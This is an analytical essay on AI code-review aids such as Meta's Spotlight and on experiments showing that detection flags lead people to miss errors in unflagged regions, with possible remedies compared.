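AI coding agents at Meta write code faster than the company's engineers can review it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system Meta built in response. One part of it, Spotlight, is an attention-directing aid. It picks out the few regions of a code change that most need a person's scrutiny and gives a reason for each, so that a reviewer can start there instead of reading every changed line.

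Spotlight first uses an AI model to read the change, its title and summary, and the full contents of the files it modifies, and to propose regions in categories such as correctness and security. A critic pass then checks whether each claim about the code is correct, whether it fits the purpose of the change and the rules of the software framework, whether the author could act on it, and whether a senior engineer would accept it. Spotlight discards any region that fails any of these five tests, sorts the rest by severity and shows the top few.

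The second stage reduces false alarms but also discards some real faults. If a real fault had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, only 59% of the real faults from the first stage would pass all five.

Meta's researchers tested Spotlight on 298 code changes that engineers had written with AI assistants. In 208, a human reviewer had raised at least one real issue. The other 90 were final versions of changes, after the engineers had resolved comments on earlier versions. The researchers counted only issues that a reviewer could have spotted from the change itself, which makes the test easier than real reviewing. An AI judge decided whether each finding matched a known issue. The table compares Spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer on the 208 changes with a known issue.

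| | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on which the tool raised anything | 24% | 58% |
| Changes where one of its top five findings was in the right place | 3% | 10% |
| Findings that matched a known issue (precision) | 4% | 11% |
| Known issues that a finding matched (recall) | 3% | 10% |

Spotlight is about three times as good as the tool it replaces, but its recall is 9.7%, so about 90% of the known issues were outside the regions it highlighted. The published recall of 25% covers all 298 changes, including 90 with nothing to find.

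The low precision is partly an artifact, because a region that no human commented on could still contain a fault. Such faults can't explain the low recall, which counts only issues that people raised. Spotlight deliberately gives less weight to matters such as style, which may explain some of the low recall. But about 70% of reviewers' comments at Meta concern the categories it prioritizes, which are correctness, security and performance. Even if all of its matches were in those categories, it would have found only about 14% of the issues there.

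Maddila and colleagues attribute the low figures to the difficulty of predicting where human reviewers will focus. That explanation is fair, but it doesn't justify skipping the unflagged regions.

### When a missing flag lets a change through

ARCTIC also measures "drift", meaning how far the AI agent's code departs from what the developer asked for. At Meta, when drift is low and Spotlight flags no regions, the author can attest that the change is correct and add it to the codebase without a colleague reviewing it first, though colleagues review some changes later. Under this rule, the absence of flags in effect counts as a sign that nothing is wrong, as it did for some readers in the headline experiments. Low drift suggests that the agent did the right job, but code can do what the developer wanted and still contain a security hole.

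In the benchmark, Spotlight raising nothing is only weak evidence that a change is clean. It raised nothing on 42% of the changes that had a known issue, and its scores on the full set imply that it raised nothing on about 62% of the clean ones. If one change in ten contains an issue like those in the benchmark, the residual-error formula gives about a 7% chance of an issue when Spotlight raises nothing. Spotlight's d-prime for telling whole changes with an issue from clean ones is about 0.5, compared with about 2 for the invented AI reviewer in the search calculations.

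The company nevertheless reports that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change since launch. It introduced the system in stages during spring 2026 and added the option to skip prior review last, so the follow-up covers a few months at most. Bugs often take longer than that to surface. The researchers also don't say how they traced defects to changes or how many changes were self-reviewed.

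The revert rate in the same report is less reassuring. Engineers later undid 0.33% of the self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Maddila and colleagues call this slightly elevated and acceptable for an early system, but it is nearly double the ordinary rate. Without the number of changes, we can't tell whether the difference is due to chance. A revert usually means something was wrong with the change, so the company may have reported no defects because it defines "defect" narrowly.

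A 0.33% revert rate implies at least 300 changes. If there were only 300, even a true defect rate of 1% would produce no defects about one time in 20. Teams also opted in, and a change had to look safe to qualify, so a comparison with ordinary changes should favor the self-reviewed ones. A stronger test would be to send a random sample of the eligible changes to a colleague for full review and count the faults Spotlight left unflagged.

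### What AI reviewers leave unflagged

The best AI reviewers now catch far more than Spotlight did, at least when the target is a confirmed bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,000 real code changes in 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people found and fixed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A model from five months earlier reached 47.7%, so the best rate is probably higher by now.

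The agent missed 20% of the bugs that a human reviewer had caught before the change was merged, but 36% of those that people noticed only afterwards, so the bugs that human reviewers had missed were also harder for the agent. The two groups came from different kinds of records, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap fits Strigini and colleagues' warning that the aid and the reader can fail on the same cases. A human reviewer working after the agent would be left with the bugs that human reviewers are worst at finding.

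The agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that a reviewer can recognize only by knowing how code elsewhere in the project works. On private code from one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required that knowledge. The agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, seldom ran the code, and were sometimes misled by a description or comment. A reviewer who has worked on the project for years may have the knowledge the agents lack, which is a good reason for that person to read the unflagged code.

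Small tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) show a similar divide. Each test used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all of them in every run. When recognizing the bug required knowledge of the function's subject, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five runs, the AI instead flagged an assumption about sorting and called the function correct. A person reading that review would see a flag in the wrong place and an explicit assurance that the rest was correct.

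Crupi and colleagues found no such divide. They collected 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on open-source changes and asked an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, to review the same files. It made only 10% of the same suggestions, and they found no link between the type of suggestion and whether the AI also made it. But 10% is about 45 matches spread over many types, so the study could have missed a real difference. The AI also made many suggestions that the reviewers had not, and the researchers judged about 40% of a sample of these worthwhile. This suggests that people and the AI noticed different things, even if the types looked alike.

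The difference between what people and AI reviewers comment on is clearest when the text under review has no compiler or test suite to check it. Many software projects now include plain-English instruction files that tell AI coding agents which commands to run and which rules to follow. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes to such files. About 25% of human reviewers' comments pointed out that something was missing, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' comments. Spelling or formatting was the subject of 3% of human comments and 19% of AI comments.

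The researchers then gave three AI reviewers 446 of these changes, along with the full project. The best one raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised, and the three together raised 6.9%.

| Concern raised by a human reviewer | Number | Most found by any one AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 10 |
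| The rule is too trivial to be useful | 146 | 1 |
| A command, path or link won't work | 134 | 9 |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5 |
| Spelling or formatting | 76 | 2 |
| The file refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 |

The AI reviewers did best on claims they could check, such as whether a command works, and found almost none of the trivial rules. The pattern isn't fully consistent, since they found about 5% of the rules that people thought should not exist and less than 3% of the formatting problems. With rates this low, the differences between rows come from only a few cases. These figures don't apply to ordinary code, where AI reviewers do far better.

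Among concerns with a recorded outcome, the code's author later acted on 71% of those that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one of them found. Both figures are inflated, because the researchers treated an author's action as one sign that a concern was valid, so the gap between them is more informative. The 55% is based on at most 132 concerns, but the gap is probably too large to be chance. For these files, it would be wrong to assume that the AI reviewers had dealt with the important problems and left only minor ones.

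Some of the AI reviewers' errors were worse than saying nothing. In one case, a human reviewer objected that an instruction file referred to a nonexistent folder, while an AI reviewer listed the file's description of the folders as a strength.

In 109 of 139 proposed changes that contained an AI-written instruction file and had both a human and an AI reviewer, the human raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed. These records can't show how many more concerns the human reviewers would have raised without seeing the AI's comments.

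## Trials of ways to keep people checking unflagged regions

A team that wants its programmers to use an AI reviewer but still read the unflagged code could warn them about the reviewer's mistakes, change how the flags look, or hide the flags until they have read the code themselves. Researchers have tested versions of all three, almost always on images and mostly with students. Many of the experiments compared two versions of an aid and had no unaided group, so they can show that one version does less harm than another, but not that people catch as many unflagged errors as they would without an aid.

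### Warnings

Two of the psychologists who ran the mammogram experiments with novices later tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people. Participants again learned to recognize a few tumors and searched mammograms with the help of red boxes, which were right, wrong or missing about as often as before. Half read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read a warning.

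The first, mild warning told participants that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly, but did not explain how to use them correctly. The second, blunt warning told participants that people had relied on the boxes and not searched properly, that the boxes were often wrong, and that they should ignore the boxes. The third experiment repeated the blunt warning with cancer in 10% of the images instead of half.

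| Effect of the warning on | Mild warning | Blunt warning, cancer common | Blunt warning, cancer rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors missed, box on the tumor | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Tumors missed, box elsewhere | No reliable change | Fewer | No reliable change |
| Tumors missed, no box | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| False alarms on healthy images with a box | No reliable change | Fewer | Fewer |

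No warning reliably changed how many tumors people missed when they saw no box, which is the situation of a programmer who gets no comments on a file. The one reduction in misses came when the box was in the wrong place, and the evidence for it is weak, since the data were only about twice as likely if the warning worked as if it did nothing. The blunt warning more clearly improved people's d-prime on images with a misplaced box, partly because they made fewer false alarms on healthy images.

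The comparison may also overstate the warning's effect, because the other group read an instruction to use the boxes. Adding the same warning to an aid that nobody had recommended might have less effect.

The blunt warning did no obvious harm, though an employer has little reason to buy an aid and then tell staff to ignore it. People who had read the warning still benefited when the box was on the tumor, which suggests that a bright red box draws the eye whatever people intend. When cancer was common, they answered about as quickly as the others (1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.7), so they don't seem to have searched for longer.

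A company could instead tell people how often the aid is right. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this online with 645 people, who each searched 200 mammograms, 12 of them with cancer. The aid flagged four, eight or ten of the 12 cancers, depending on the group. The experimenters told half of the groups what share of cancers the aid would flag. This did not change how many cancers people missed, but it increased false alarms with the two less accurate aids. The count of misses combined flagged and unflagged cancers, so people could have missed fewer of one kind and more of the other without changing the total.

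Kunar and colleagues suggest that the figures made people trust the aid too much. The figures are also easy to misread. People who heard that the aid would highlight the cancer 67% of the time may have thought that 67% of the flags were correct, but only eight of the 57 flags in that condition (14%) were on a cancer. That misreading would lead people to report too many cancers, as these participants did. A fairer test would give people both percentages and tell them how many unflagged cancers to expect.

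### The wording of a message

*The message matters* builds on the finding about warnings and tests whether an aid's wording could have a similar effect. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments with 152 students in total. The aid displayed a message beside the mammogram instead of marking the image. Cancer was present in 30 of the 300 images. The aid indicated possible cancer in 20 of those 30 and in 90 of the 270 healthy images.

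In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the aid suspected cancer, reading "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, every image had a message, and those in which the aid did not suspect cancer were labeled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Students missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspected images. False alarms were about the same in all four experiments. Showing a message on every image led to more misses, and to a larger gap in misses between cancers the aid had caught and those it had not. A "Cancer Absent" message seems to have discouraged searching more than a blank space did.

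This result is compatible with the headline experiments, where adding "TRUE" stamps stopped people from trusting unstamped headlines too much, because the labels covered different things. The "TRUE" stamps appeared only on headlines that fact-checkers had examined, while "Cancer Absent" appeared on everything the aid had passed, including the ten cancers it had missed. A code-checking aid that marked every examined line as "no problem found" would also put that label on errors it had missed, although it would at least show which lines it had skipped.

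The definite wording produced the fewest misses overall, but it also widened the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers. Its advantage may come largely from people following correct messages more often. Part of it may also be due to chance. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspected images, students missed a larger share of the cancers with a message than of those without one, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. These experiments had no condition without an aid, so they can't show whether any of the four versions kept the aid from increasing misses of unflagged cancers.

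### Marks that show strength of evidence

An ordinary flag looks the same whether the aid's confidence is high or low. The three researchers who ran the first letter experiment later tested marks that show the confidence level. Each display had six clusters of colored dots. In some displays, one cluster was a target, whose dots tended toward red instead of blue-green. Participants picked the cluster that looked most like a target and rated how sure they were.

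With all-or-nothing marks, a ring appeared around 90% of the targets and 10% of the other clusters. With graded marks, every cluster had a ring, colored from gray to turquoise as the aid's evidence grew stronger. People were better at telling displays with a target from displays without one when the marks were graded, and they took no longer. The advantage was weaker in a second experiment with 12 people, and was similar whether targets appeared in half of the displays or a tenth.

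In the third experiment, the researchers graded only the marks strong enough to count as flags and left the other clusters unmarked. This also beat the all-or-nothing marks and was not reliably worse than grading everything. The benefit of grading therefore seems to come mostly from knowing which flags to take seriously, and less from information about unflagged places.

Graded marks could still help people find unflagged errors, because a reader who can dismiss weak flags quickly has more time for everything else. These experiments didn't test that, because people could see all six clusters at once and had little to search, and the researchers measured accuracy over all targets together. The aid also had information that people could not see, which is the best case for a person working with an aid.

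Some aids for mammograms have varied the size of their marks to show how confident the aid is. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) found that readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had larger marks, whether the women had cancerous masses or were healthy. Larger marks are therefore useful only if the aid's confidence is justified.

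### Flags shown only on request

If flags draw attention away from the rest of the material, one remedy is to hide them until the reader asks. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested this with just over 40 people, who searched synthetic images resembling breast tissue for clusters of tiny specks. When they clicked on a place that looked suspicious, the aid showed its flag there, if it had one, with a confidence score from 1 to 100. The aid flagged 36 of the 40 targets and placed an average of two false flags per image.

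| | No aid | Flags on request |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| False marks per image | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Share of the image examined | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Time per image | 12.1 s | 13.4 s |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. People with the aid examined as much of each image as people without it, so hiding the flags until people asked seems to have kept attention from narrowing, but it also removed the aid's benefit. A flag that appears only on request can't help someone who hasn't noticed the target, and the typical participant asked about only 15 of the 36 flagged targets.

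The hidden flags could still cause misses in another way. The typical participant clicked on about 107 places where the aid had no flag and marked only about 1% of them as targets. Du-Crow and colleagues think people took the lack of a flag as reassurance. Most of these dismissals were right, because at most four of the places could have held a target that the aid had missed. But skilled mammogram readers can miss cancers by dismissing places in the same way. A programmer who asks an AI whether a line is a problem and is told "no" is in the same position as these participants.

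Radiologists have done better with such aids. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a study in which a measure of their accuracy rose from 83% to 86% with no increase in recalls. Radiologists know which parts of a breast deserve suspicion, so they may ask about the right places more often than novices searching artificial images.

In a second experiment, all participants could request flags, and half of the images also had a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the whole image was to contain a target. People spent longer on high-scoring images and less time on low-scoring ones. They made more false marks on the high-scoring images but did not find reliably more targets. Code reviewers might similarly skim a file that has a low overall score.

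When an aid shows its flags only on request, people might not request them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), 20 students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer, and could call up the aid's flags whenever they wanted. They did so on only 34% of the images.

### Reading unaided first

In a second experiment, Kunar gave people no choice about seeing the flags, which appeared either with the mammogram or after people had searched it. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, with no increase in false alarms. This is direct evidence for searching before seeing the flags, as radiologists are meant to do with the ImageChecker. It comes from a search for rare targets, where the blunt warning failed to reduce misses.

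People who expect a second look may be careless about the first. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 people, who each searched images both with and without an aid, and tracked the eye movements of 48 of them. On the first look, before the flags appeared, people examined less of each image than when they searched without an aid.

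Despite the careless first look, people found more of the flagged targets than they did unaided and about as many of the unflagged ones. The second look may have made up for the first, or any loss may have been too small for the experiment to detect. With this order, people also made more false alarms than they did without the aid.

The search model from the code example gives a rough idea of the time involved. In the table, the programmer again has 40 minutes and an aid that catches 75% of the errors. The programmer is assumed to read every line first, at an even pace and without seeing the flags, and then spend the remaining time on the flagged lines.

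| Unaided reading | Time on flagged lines | Flagged errors found | Unflagged errors found | Errors found, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 min | 24 min | 96% | 21% | 7.8 |
| 20 min | 20 min | 94% | 26% | 7.7 |
| 30 min | 10 min | 82% | 36% | 7.1 |
| 40 min, no flags | – | 45% | 45% | 4.5 |

The first row shows the best possible division of the time, which gives the same result whichever part comes first. An even split finds almost as many errors in total and a few more of the errors that the aid missed. Thirty minutes of unaided reading cuts the loss in unflagged regions from 24 points to 9, but finds about 0.7 fewer errors overall. These figures assume that programmers read as carefully on the first pass as the model requires, and the eye-tracking data suggest that they might not.

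### Marking every item

Psychologists have also tried drawing attention to every item. In *Errors in Visual Search*, by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, people looked for a T among Ls in displays of 24 letters on a noisy background. In some displays, a yellow box surrounded every letter, so the boxes did not indicate which one was the T. Each display appeared twice, so the researchers could compare the same person's search with and without boxes.

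In both of their experiments, which had 20 participants each, the boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, which barely differed from the background. Eye tracking showed that without boxes, people often never looked near the faint Ts they missed. With boxes, they looked in more places and closer to the faint Ts, but they were no better at judging what they saw, and most of the remaining misses were Ts they had looked at and failed to recognize.

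The boxes' effect on search time varied. They did not reliably slow people down in the first experiment. In the second, they slowed the search for clearer Ts without improving accuracy, and in an earlier online study they slowed people down but reduced misses. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* (Hulleman, Li and Wolfe, 2025) reports that on displays without a T, the boxes had no effect on time or accuracy in either eye-tracking experiment. This is encouraging because most of the material people check contains no error. Two other methods from the earlier study, a yellow dot that briefly appeared at random places and a window that moved across the display in a spiral, did not help.

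None of these displays had selective flags, so the experiments can't show whether boxing every item would counteract a flag on one of them. The method also needs material that divides into items, and a mammogram has no list of places where a tumor could be. Code divides into lines, but the lines are as easy to see as the clearer letters, and boxes made no difference to accuracy with those letters. Reviewers miss errors in code more often because they didn't understand a line than because they didn't see it.

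### Assigning people to unflagged cases

The remedies so far are meant to change how one person searches. An organization could instead make checking the unflagged material a separate task. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for the US food assistance program. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of total benefits will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. They can avoid this by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but they don't have enough staff to check every case.

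The simulation used real records of past payment errors but a hypothetical AI and hypothetical reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case file, such as a mistyped wage, and none of those that don't, such as a job that the applicant never mentioned. Four in five flags are correct. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

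He compared three strategies for the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%. Reviewers could check only the AI's flags, do ordinary checks on the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest, or check the flags and then do ordinary checks on the unflagged cases.

| Jurisdictions brought below 6%, of 27 | Flags only | Ordinary checks only | Flags, then ordinary checks of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
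| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 25 | 27 |

Reviewing unflagged cases matters most when the AI misses many kinds of error. With the narrower AI, adding this review to the flags brings 11 more jurisdictions below the threshold than flags alone. Where both strategies reached the target, ordinary checks alone typically cost about seven times as much as ordinary checks combined with flags.

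The simulation assumes that reviewers who have just worked through the AI's flags will check an unflagged case as well as they would have without the AI, so it leaves out the behavior that the experiments measured. Chohlas-Wood tested what would happen if ordinary checks worked more than 50% of the time, but not if they worked less often, as they would if reviewers assumed that an unflagged case was probably fine. The combined strategy also never searches the rest of a case that has a flag, which is one reason Washington, D.C., falls just short of the target. Searching those cases fully would generally have left more errors uncorrected for the same staff time.

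Checking the riskiest unflagged cases finds the most errors per hour, but checking a random sample would also show whether the aid is getting worse. The random sample has to be large because errors are rare. In the code example, 0.7% of unflagged lines contain an error, so a sample of 1,000 would include about seven errors, and a reviewer might find half of them.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

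The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports using them to help people catch errors the aid misses. A remedy with a solid effect only on other outcomes ranks lower.

| Remedy | Effect on missed errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided reading first | Fewer misses overall than with immediate flags; no reliable loss on unflagged targets in a second experiment | More reading time; a less thorough first look; more false alarms than without an aid |
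| 2. Blunt warning | Fewer misses with a misplaced flag in one experiment of two; no change where there was no flag | None found for correct flags |
| 3. Definite message on suspected cases only | Fewest misses of four versions, with no unaided comparison | No more false alarms |
| 4. Box around every item | Fewer misses of faint targets in repeated experiments, but without selective flags | Slower searches in some experiments |
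| 5. Graded marks | Better accuracy overall in three small experiments; unflagged targets not measured | No extra time |
| 6. Flags on request | No change for novices, though radiologists improved overall | People often don't ask |
| 7. Ordinary checks of unflagged cases | Large benefit, in a simulation only | Staff time |
| 8. Mild warning or accuracy figure | No reduction in misses | More false alarms with accuracy figures |

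Researchers have tried methods similar to a few of these on text, such as putting "TRUE" stamps on headlines and coloring every phrase of an AI answer. They have also adjusted a spell checker's threshold, but without measuring unflagged errors. No one seems to have run a controlled test, on prose or code, of having people read unaided first, giving blunt warnings, showing flags on request, or organizing checks of unflagged passages.

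Having people check the work before they see the aid's output would be easy to test. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers started from GPT-4's review. Another group could finish their own review before seeing GPT-4's, and the researchers could compare how many of GPT-4's missed faults each group reported.
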